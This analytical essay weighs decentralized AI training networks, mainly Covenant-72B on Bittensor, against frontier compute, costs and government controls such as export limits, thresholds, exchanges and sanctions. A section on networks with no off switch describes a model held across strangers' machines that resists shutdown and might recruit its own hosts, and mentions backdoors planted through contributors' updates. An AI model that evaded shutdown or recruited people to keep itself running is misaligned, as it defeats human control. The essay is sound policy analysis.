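By Epoch AI's count, the largest decentralized runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would gain on the frontier by a factor of four each year. A gap of G would close after t years, where

(20 / 5)^t = G, so t = ln(G) / ln(4)

Counting from the end of 2026, a 200-fold gap would close in 3.8 years, in the autumn of 2030, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in 5.0 years, at the end of 2031. Epoch AI gives a figure of five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000-fold.

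The 20-fold rate probably won't last, because it began from almost nothing. Dividing the largest runs of 2025 by 600,000 gives at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about half an hour. From there, a few enthusiasts with ordinary servers could multiply the record many times over. Covenant-72B started from about 300 H100-equivalents, and the same growth over runs of the same length would require:

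| Years after Covenant-72B | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 120,000 |
| 3 | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 48 million |

A well-funded start-up could rent 6,000. The third-year number is eight times what the largest data centres held at the end of 2025, and the fourth-year number is about equal to the entire world stock in late 2026.

Growth already seems to have slowed. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, and 16 months later Covenant AI reported its run, which used eight times as much compute. That is growth of slightly less than fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. At 20-fold growth a year, the record would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December 2026, and no open network is known to have trained a model that large. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but open networks will not catch up if their runs grow only as fast as the frontier.

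Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their rapid growth could last three to six years. At 20-fold a year it would end sooner:

ln(50) / ln(20) ≈ 1.3 years

ln(5,000) / ln(20) ≈ 2.8 years

Even with Bitcoin's resources, open networks' rapid growth would then end well before they caught up with frontier developers. If frontier training runs grew fivefold a year, they would go from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2.8 years, about 16 times as much as a network with Bitcoin's money could manage. Epoch AI judges that open networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, and these calculations support that judgement more strongly than Epoch's own catch-up date does. The weakest assumption is that frontier compute will keep growing fivefold a year. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a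 company can stay at the frontier of capability with slower growth in compute.

### Who would pay for a frontier run

Renting chips gives a simple way to price a large run. At the speed that Covenant-72B's chips reached, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ / (4.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 62 million B200-hours

or about $250 million at an assumed $4 an hour. An ordinary cluster that ran its chips at half their top speed would need only $100 million. Matching the largest models of 2025 would cost an open network about $1.2 billion. At the same price, the work merged into Covenant-72B was worth $1.2 million.

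Bittensor is the obvious network to compare this with. It has created about 3,600 TAO a day since its halving in December 2025, and 41% of what subnets receive goes to miners. At $262 per TAO, the price after Covenant AI's departure, miners on all subnets together would earn

3,600 × 0.41 × $262 ≈ $390,000 a day

or $39 million in 100 days. This would pay for less than a sixth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, even if every subnet gave up its own work to support it. One popular subnet that received a tenth of the total could pay for about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over three times Covenant-72B.

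Even these sums assume that miners can sell their tokens at the current price. Cloud companies charge in dollars, so miners who rent computing power have to sell most of the tokens they earn. Large sales lower the price and, under Bittensor's rules, also reduce the subnet's future income. A training run could therefore reduce its own funding unless investors kept buying the token.

| Source of money | Amount | What it would buy at Covenant-72B's efficiency |
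|---|---|---|
| All Bittensor miners' pay for 100 days | $39 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Venture capital raised by decentralized training start-ups by mid-2025 | $145 million | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| All Bitcoin miners' rewards for 100 days | $3.9 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, July–September 2026 | almost $10 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The venture capital figure comes from Kryś and colleagues, who added up the funding of six start-ups. The largest were Nous Research ($50 million) and Gensyn ($43 million). None of the six could spend all that money on one training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives the figure for Anthropic. Most of that spending probably went on serving customers and on experiments, but the company almost certainly gets more training out of each dollar than an open network would. It spends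 as much in a day and a half as all of Bittensor's miners would earn in a year.

If a network's token were as valuable as Bitcoin, a week's rewards could pay for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. But people buy Bitcoin for the coin itself and don't expect mining to produce anything else they can sell. A training network would produce a model, though it is difficult to charge for one that anyone can download. If the network kept the model private and charged for access, it would look more like an ordinary AI company, with customers and revenue that a government could find.

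Donors may be a more realistic source of money for models of moderate size. The Huang foundation's gift is paying for five times as much training compute as Covenant-72B used, but it went to a project with a known organiser, not to a permissionless network. A government or a rich individual could fund an open network the same way, and would then be an obvious party to question about it.

### Memory and home computers

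A shortage of memory chips makes it harder to expand a network of home computers. The companies that make memory for AI chips also supply it for ordinary computers and graphics cards. AI companies pay more, so manufacturers have shifted production towards them, and consumer memory prices have risen steeply since late 2025.

Layer-by-layer training at home depends on memory, and Pluralis-8B already required far more than most gaming computers have. When memory is expensive, manufacturers have less reason to add more to consumer graphics cards, and households keep their old machines for longer. People who already own suitable computers can still join, but fewer others will buy one. Data-centre chips need even more memory, but their buyers can outbid households, so the shortage probably makes open networks rely even more on professional owners.

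### Today's capabilities with less compute

An open network may not need to reach the frontier to be dangerous. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a network that stays far behind the newest models could still train a model as capable as today's best within a few years. Epoch AI expects that decentralized models won't trail very far behind the frontier, because of better methods and more efficient hardware.

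The speed of this can be estimated. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, about 200 times Covenant-72B, and that the requirement falls by a factor of a each year while the largest open run grows by a factor of g. They meet after

t = ln(200) / ln(a × g) years

| Yearly growth of open runs | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |
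| Fivefold | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 20-fold | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |

Nesov thinks the improvements available in 2026 achieved roughly a threefold fall. With fivefold growth, an open network would reach the capability in about two years, using 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, this would cost around $30 million, less than all of Bittensor's miners would earn in 100 days. Money is therefore a much weaker obstacle here than it is to matching the frontier. If the network lost five-sixths of its compute to having many replicas, it would need about eight months longer.

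backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publication is meant to be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. backslashN fears that if frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Nesov replies that whether they are enough depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a model of that level would still need 10²⁶ FLOP after a threefold improvement in efficiency, and its successors would need more.

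The table also assumes that an open network can use the same improvements as the leading companies, which is doubtful because companies keep many of them secret. Some methods also help less in smaller runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 at 10²⁰. This difference should matter less for a network that has reached 10²⁵ FLOP than for one still far below it. The price of using AI is also a poor guide to training compute. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology, but that is the price of running finished models.

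Reinforcement learning could help an open network more than the table suggests. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. Anthropic tested the models under different settings, so the scores are only roughly comparable. They still show that later training, the part that suits scattered machines best, can improve a model a lot.

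However, because some companies publish strong models, an open network would rarely be the first to make a dangerous capability widely available. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) finds that the best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. Some downloadable models can already do harm cheaply. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. A network that took two years to match a new closed model would finish about 20 months after a downloadable equivalent appeared, too late to make much difference.

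That would change if governments banned companies from publishing their models' weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. After a ban, an open network could start from models people had already downloaded. It would need only enough compute to add the missing capability, which could be far less than a frontier training run takes.

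## Which controls would still work

A government could try to restrain an open network with the controls it already uses on companies, such as export licences and orders against a named developer. Covenant-72B is the best current example of what those controls would have to restrain. The table compares it with a hypothetical run that does a hundred times as much computing in the same 91 days, with chips working at the same speed.

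| | Covenant-72B | Run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B200 chips whose work enters the model | 135 | 13,500 |
| Eight-chip servers | 17 | 1,700 |
| Electricity | 240 kilowatts | 24 megawatts |
| Cost of renting the servers | $1.2 million | $120 million |

The larger run would cost about three times what all of Bittensor's miners earn in that time, so nobody is likely to attempt it soon. Its total training compute would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the American threshold.

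A well-funded organisation hiding its own hardware is a separate problem. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judged this feasible at extra cost and recommended chip tracking and whistleblower programmes to counter it.

### Chip supply and export controls

Export controls could not have stopped Covenant-72B, because anyone in a permitted country can buy or rent 135 chips. The larger run would need about 30,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 0.1% of the world's stock. Governments would have to restrict domestic sales as well as exports to keep so few chips away from a network. Even then, chips already sold would keep working for years.

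Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect export controls to stay relevant, because the new training methods change how developers can use chips but not how many they need. This is convincing for rivalry between countries, since a state without advanced chips can link its older machines over the internet, but they will still do less arithmetic per unit of electricity. The argument is weaker for an open network, whose contributors can all live where the chips are legal and whose model may be free to everyone. Covenant AI released its model under the Apache License, which allows commercial use, so a laboratory in a country under export controls can use it without training its own.

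Some proposals would restrict fast networking equipment as well as chips. Ramiah and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, call the value of this "increasingly questionable", since large-scale training can now be done with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between machines. But restricting the links inside a server would still affect open networks too, because each of Covenant-72B's peers split its copy of the model across eight B200s that exchanged data at every step.

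The same review calls Mueller's position the strongest sceptical one in the literature. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. That would be right if ordinary home computers could handle the largest training runs. As long as those runs depend on servers that cost half a million dollars each, governments need to govern far fewer machines.

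### Large sites and rented servers

Satellite images and grid records would not reveal either network. The larger run's 24 megawatts would be noticeable at a single site, but if fifty owners shared the load equally, each would need less than half a megawatt, which a room in a commercial data centre can supply.

This limits the reassurance that Heim and Pilz offer in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, which rests on how few companies could host a frontier run. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, adds that the internet is too slow and unreliable to train a frontier model on ordinary computers. Covenant-72B refutes neither argument, since it used data-centre servers and was far from the frontier. But the larger run would use about half as much compute as the upper limit for most of 2026's Claude models, and it would not need any of those companies as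 contributors. Heim, Pilz and Erdil were speaking in March 2025, and Erdil called the effects of reinforcement learning highly uncertain.

An open run is easy to discover, however, because its organiser has to tell strangers where to find the software, the model and the data in order to recruit them. Lidin and colleagues explain that each of Covenant AI's peers on Bittensor also posted a key on the blockchain that let anyone read its uploads. An official could follow such a run as closely as any participant, or join it. Governments would mostly lack information about who owns the machines in a permissionless run and where they are, although Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralized training in general erodes governments' ability to detect training.

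Cloud companies could supply part of that information, because some peers rent servers from them. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) conclude that cloud companies could probably detect, in practice, customers who split one large job into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit. Kryś and colleagues were less optimistic a year earlier.

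An open network is a harder case for such rules, even though nobody is hiding. Its peers really are separate customers, and each does only a small part of the work. In either run, one server's share is

(4.8 × 10²³) / 17 ≈ 2.8 × 10²² FLOP

or about a 3,500th of the 10²⁶ threshold. A rule that counted each customer's use would therefore miss the larger run just as it missed Covenant-72B. A rule about the purpose of the work could reach both. Microsoft has barred customers from mining cryptocurrency on its cloud without permission since December 2022, and a government could require a similar rule for token-funded training. It would not affect peers who own their servers.

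### Thresholds and named developers

Covenant-72B is below every threshold for the most advanced models, but the larger run would be nearly five times over the EU's threshold. Anyone could check this, because an open network has to tell its participants the number of model parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and the compute can be estimated as 6 × N × D. For a closed model, regulators mostly depend on what the company reports, so it is easier to check whether an open network has crossed a threshold.

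Thresholds work less well for models that someone downloads and improves. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1-high took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, yet this training improved the model greatly. At a tenth of the original compute, the same treatment for DeepSeek v3 would take

0.1 × (3.3 × 10²⁴) = 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

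That is less than Covenant-72B's total and well below a third of the original model's training compute, the point at which the European Commission treats whoever modifies a model as its new provider. So a network no larger than today's could do a substantial amount of reasoning training without passing any threshold. It might gain less from this than OpenAI did, because companies now usually do such training themselves before they publish a model.

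Legal duties on a developer would work against Covenant AI, which put its own name and those of its researchers on the model. They would probably also work against the larger run, because somebody would have to raise $120 million and persuade hundreds of owners to join, which is difficult to do anonymously. Bitcoin's inventor stayed anonymous, but he could leave the network to run without him once he had published the rules and the software. Organisers of training runs have had to stay involved to choose data, change settings and rescue stalled runs, which makes them easier to find.

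An organiser can still live in a country that doesn't cooperate. A government would then need to influence the run through somebody else.

### Who else a government could approach

Concentration inside open networks creates several such people and companies. Some are much easier to replace than others.

| Point of contact | What it could do | How the network might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Large peers | Withdraw their servers | Replace a few from the surplus; slow down if most leave |
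| Main validator | Refuse a peer's work or stop scoring | Let another large stakeholder take over |
| Storage company | Close the accounts that peers use | Move to a compatible service |
| Exchanges | Stop trading the token | Use exchanges abroad, with fewer buyers |
| Core developers | Halt payments or change the rules | Copy the software and persuade everyone to move |

Covenant-72B depended on Cloudflare for every exchange, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be only as reliable as its storage provider. But its software uses a standard that other storage companies also support, so closing the account would have interrupted the run, but a determined organiser could have resumed it within days. An order covering all the major storage companies at once would have had much more effect.

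Exchanges would still be a point of control because contributors who rent servers have to sell their tokens to pay the bill. The main exchanges check their customers' identities and need government licences to operate. They can also act quickly when they see a risk, as Kraken did when it stopped accepting Monero deposits during Qubic's campaign. Some of the largest token holders are ordinary companies, such as Yuma, whose parent company an American regulator could easily contact.

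The clearest demonstration of power over an open AI network came when Bittensor's own developers halted it. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) describes a theft that began at 7:06 p.m. on 2 July 2024. A thief had planted a fake version of Bittensor's software in a public software library, and it sent users' private keys to the thief's server. The Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it put the network's validators behind a firewall, which stopped all transactions. The network was still halted about 35 hours later.

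The developers used the switch to protect users, but a court could order a foundation to use it for another purpose. Halting the blockchain would have stopped the payments and removed most contributors' reason to continue, though it would not have erased any peer's copy of a model or turned off a chip. Bittensor has changed since 2024, but two of the three keyholders could still change its rules in mid-2026.

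Removing an organiser is less likely to end a project permanently. Bittensor's Subnet 3 continued after Covenant AI left, although the subnet's new system, Teutonic, does not combine many owners' chips in one large training run.

Growth would probably make some of these points stronger. In Covenant-72B's design, each peer downloads about 2 gigabytes from every other peer at every merge. With 1,700 peers, that would come to

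1,700 × 2 gigabytes = 3.4 terabytes

which takes about 15 hours at the stated download speed of 500 megabits per second, while a round of computing lasts 20 minutes. The organiser would have to admit fewer and larger peers, or use central servers to add the messages together. Either way, a government would find a small number of substantial operators whose cooperation the run could not do without.

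### What sanctions did to cryptocurrency networks

Cryptocurrency mining pools offer some evidence on whether such operators obey. They have rarely enforced sanctions for long. In spring 2021 Marathon, a listed American mining company, announced that its pool would exclude payments involving sanctioned addresses. It dropped the policy within weeks, after Bitcoin users objected. In 2023, after b10c reported that F2Pool seemed to be filtering payments, the pool's co-founder said he would turn the filter off.

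A pool that filters payments achieves little unless nearly all the others do the same. Suppose that nine in ten blocks exclude a certain payment and a new block appears every 12 seconds, as in today's Ethereum. Ten minutes is 50 blocks, so the chance that the payment is still waiting after ten minutes is only

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

The most thorough test was the US action against Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Users deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and later use a secret key to withdraw it to a different account. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using Tornado Cash, saying that criminals and others had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019.

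*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the effects of the sanctions on Tornado Cash. The number of transactions fell by about 72% and stayed low, and the service's token lost about 60% from its peak the day before the sanctions. Yet the amount of money in all but the largest kind of pool later rose above its earlier level, so the service remained usable for people willing to break or ignore the sanctions.

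Participants further from the user responded less. In Ethereum, companies called builders usually assemble the blocks, and a randomly chosen participant picks one to add to the record. Some builders left out Tornado Cash payments, but the share of blocks containing these payments generally rose. In August 2023 a court ruled for the Treasury, and several large builders then began to exclude the payments. After that, two builders made more than half of the blocks that still included them.

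Proposers barely changed their behavior. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that the two largest proposers, with about 40% of blocks between them, went on accepting the payments. From August 2023, one builder, Titan, produced nearly all of the blocks in which they did so. These blocks paid 15–23% less in fees than others, so the two proposers were not doing it for money. The researchers conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship depends on a few large participants who believe in it. It could therefore disappear if they changed their minds or if a government put enough pressure on them.

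On 26 November 2024 the Treasury lost in a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, which held that programs nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions law (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*). The court rejected a lower court's comparison of the programs to vending machines, because a vending machine has an owner and not even Tornado Cash's creators could alter or switch off these programs (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025). The Treasury did not appeal, and it lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

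Prosecutors had more success against Tornado Cash's developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025 an American jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Neither conviction shut the service down, though both would worry anyone considering a similar project.

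An open training network is much more exposed than Tornado Cash was. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning protects programs that nobody controls, while Covenant AI could change its run at any time and Bittensor's keyholders can change the network's rules. Tornado Cash also needed only a few willing builders to process a payment. A training run needs most of its contributors to stay for months. If a ban drove away 72% of the computing power and nobody replaced it, a 91-day run would take

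91 / (1 − 0.72) = 325 days

A fall in the token's price would do further damage, because a training network pays its contributors in tokens and loses computing power when the tokens are worth less. Tornado Cash did not depend on its token in this way, since its users brought their own money.

This evidence is limited because the sanctions came from one country and applied to Americans. Many builders and proposers were free to ignore them, and many contributors to a training run would be too. China's ban on mining had a similar weakness. If a network paid well and enough countries tolerated it, its contributors could move or be replaced.

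### Stopping a run and recalling a model

A government may want to stop a model's training, recall it after release, or prevent people from running it. A named company can do the first two almost immediately. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company disagreed with the order but cut off every customer to ensure it complied. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

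Covenant AI could have stopped its training run just as fast, but nobody could recall the model now. Lidin and colleagues published the finished model and several earlier versions, and there is no way to know how many people have copies. This would be true however Covenant AI had trained the model. Meta cannot recall its Llama models either, although it trained them in its own data centres.

Kryś and colleagues point out that the use of a model can still be controlled to some extent after its weights are published. Anyone can download the weights, but serving a large model to many people takes specialised chips that most users can't afford and that are usually housed in large data centres. A government could ask the owners of those chips to stop serving the model. Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully decentralized network might remove this last option by running the model on its members'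 machines, with nobody in charge.

### Whether a network could have no off switch

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, gave the best-known version of this worry in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He describes a network in which contributors would earn a share in the model they train and users would pay them for access. The model would stay divided among the contributors' machines, so that nobody could copy the whole model for less than it would cost to train it again. Long has a direct commercial interest, since Pluralis is trying to build such networks.

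He still calls the lack of an off switch the most significant long-term risk of his proposal. The model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. Stopping it would require the contributors to leave together, and each would lose income by leaving. If the model were valuable, newcomers would have a reason to replace them, and a model able to influence people might recruit those newcomers itself.

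A simple calculation shows why closing part of a network may not be enough. Imagine a model in eight parts, each held by k machines, and suppose that a crackdown removes 70% of all machines at random. A part disappears only if every machine holding it goes offline, so the chance that the whole model survives is

(1 − 0.7^k)⁸

This is 23% with five machines for each part and 99% with twenty. A model like Covenant-72B, at two bytes per parameter, could fit in about eight gaming cards, so having twenty machines for each part would take only 160 cards. Running a model across strangers' machines is also possible. Long cites Petals, a volunteer project that ran a 70-billion-parameter model at up to six tokens per second, which is slow but usable.

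Real losses would not be random, though, because machines may share a hosting company, a country or a source of updates. Contributors would also need working software and a token that somebody will buy. No existing network is free of these dependencies. Even the Pluralis-8B run could not have continued without Pluralis's own machines. Long's problem applies to a kind of network that nobody has yet built at any scale.

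Long suggests that outsiders could stop a dangerous training run in an emergency by sabotaging it. If the network checks only a sample of contributors' work and makes those it catches cheating forfeit a deposit, outsiders willing to lose a lot of money could keep joining and submitting bad work until the run failed. Near-perfect checking would prevent this, leaving only physical measures such as cutting communications. For now, cryptographic proofs of training require so much computation that open networks will probably keep relying on partial checks.

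Despite all this, Long argues that such networks would lower the overall risk from AI. His case has several parts:

- The recipe and the data would be public, so users would know how the model was made and could look for hidden or harmful behaviour. Companies keep both secret.
- Nobody could strip out a model's safeguards alone, as people can with downloaded weights, because changes would need the contributors' approval.
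- Companies and countries would have less reason to race each other if cooperation produced better models than any of them could train alone.

The first point has some merit, but Long goes too far in saying that openness removes the danger of poisoned models altogether. A contributor could still plant a backdoor through its own updates, and a public recipe would not reveal it. Outsiders also could not examine the finished weights if the network kept them divided.

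How well contributor approval works as a control depends on who holds the votes. On Bittensor, about a dozen large holders have most of the stake in a typical subnet. They would decide which changes are safe, even though they would profit from a model that did more of what customers asked.

The argument about racing depends on open networks gathering more computing power than any company. In support, Long estimates that Bitcoin uses about 17 gigawatts of electricity, roughly 70 times the 0.24 gigawatts that the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. But AI equipment costs roughly 15 times as much per watt as mining equipment, so Bitcoin's advantage in equipment value is only about fivefold, and large companies have bought far more chips since. No open training network has come near even Meta's 2024 total.

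### Decentralization as a check on power

People can reject Long's predictions and still want open networks. Kryś and colleagues cite writers who want capable models in many hands because they fear that a few AI companies or governments could leave everyone else without economic or political influence. Collectively owned models might offer some protection against this. Kryś and colleagues also see a practical benefit in training on private data, such as conversations or vehicle data, that never leaves its owner's machine.

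The order against Anthropic supports this side too. It shows that a government can withdraw a dangerous model quickly, but also that one government could take a product away from customers worldwide over a security flaw that Anthropic considered minor. Martin notes that the company was already in dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models. A few weeks after the order, Axios reported, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after the same government asked it to. Foreign businesses that depended on either company had no say in these decisions.

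Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor suggests that open networks are not yet much of an alternative. Their users depend on a handful of token holders and developers, who answer to fewer rules than a government does. The case for tolerating these networks is that they might become a better alternative and can do little harm at their present size. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralization by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists, and take no position on whether it is good overall. They think governments may not need to intervene if these networks stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

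### Easier ways to lose control

By that standard, today's networks add very little, because developers have already published the weights of far better models and cannot recall them. Axios describes Chinese companies releasing downloadable models that rival Claude Opus 4.8. Long predicted in 2024 that companies would stop giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but two years later they have not stopped. Someone who wants a capable model without supervision can download one in an afternoon, without needing a token or strangers' servers.

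Smuggling chips is a simpler route for a state or company that wants to train its own model. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a smuggling ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, with over fifteen times the computing power of Covenant-72B's network. The buyer can put them all in one building with fast connections, which avoids the losses that come with many replicas. The buyer also doesn't have to share the model or reveal its plans to anyone who wants to join.

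Chip registries and location checks are therefore more useful against smugglers than against open networks. Neither would control weights that a company publishes. If governments persuaded companies to stop publishing weights, open networks would become a more attractive way to get an uncontrolled model. The organisers, large peers and exchanges would then matter much more, so governments would benefit from identifying them beforehand.
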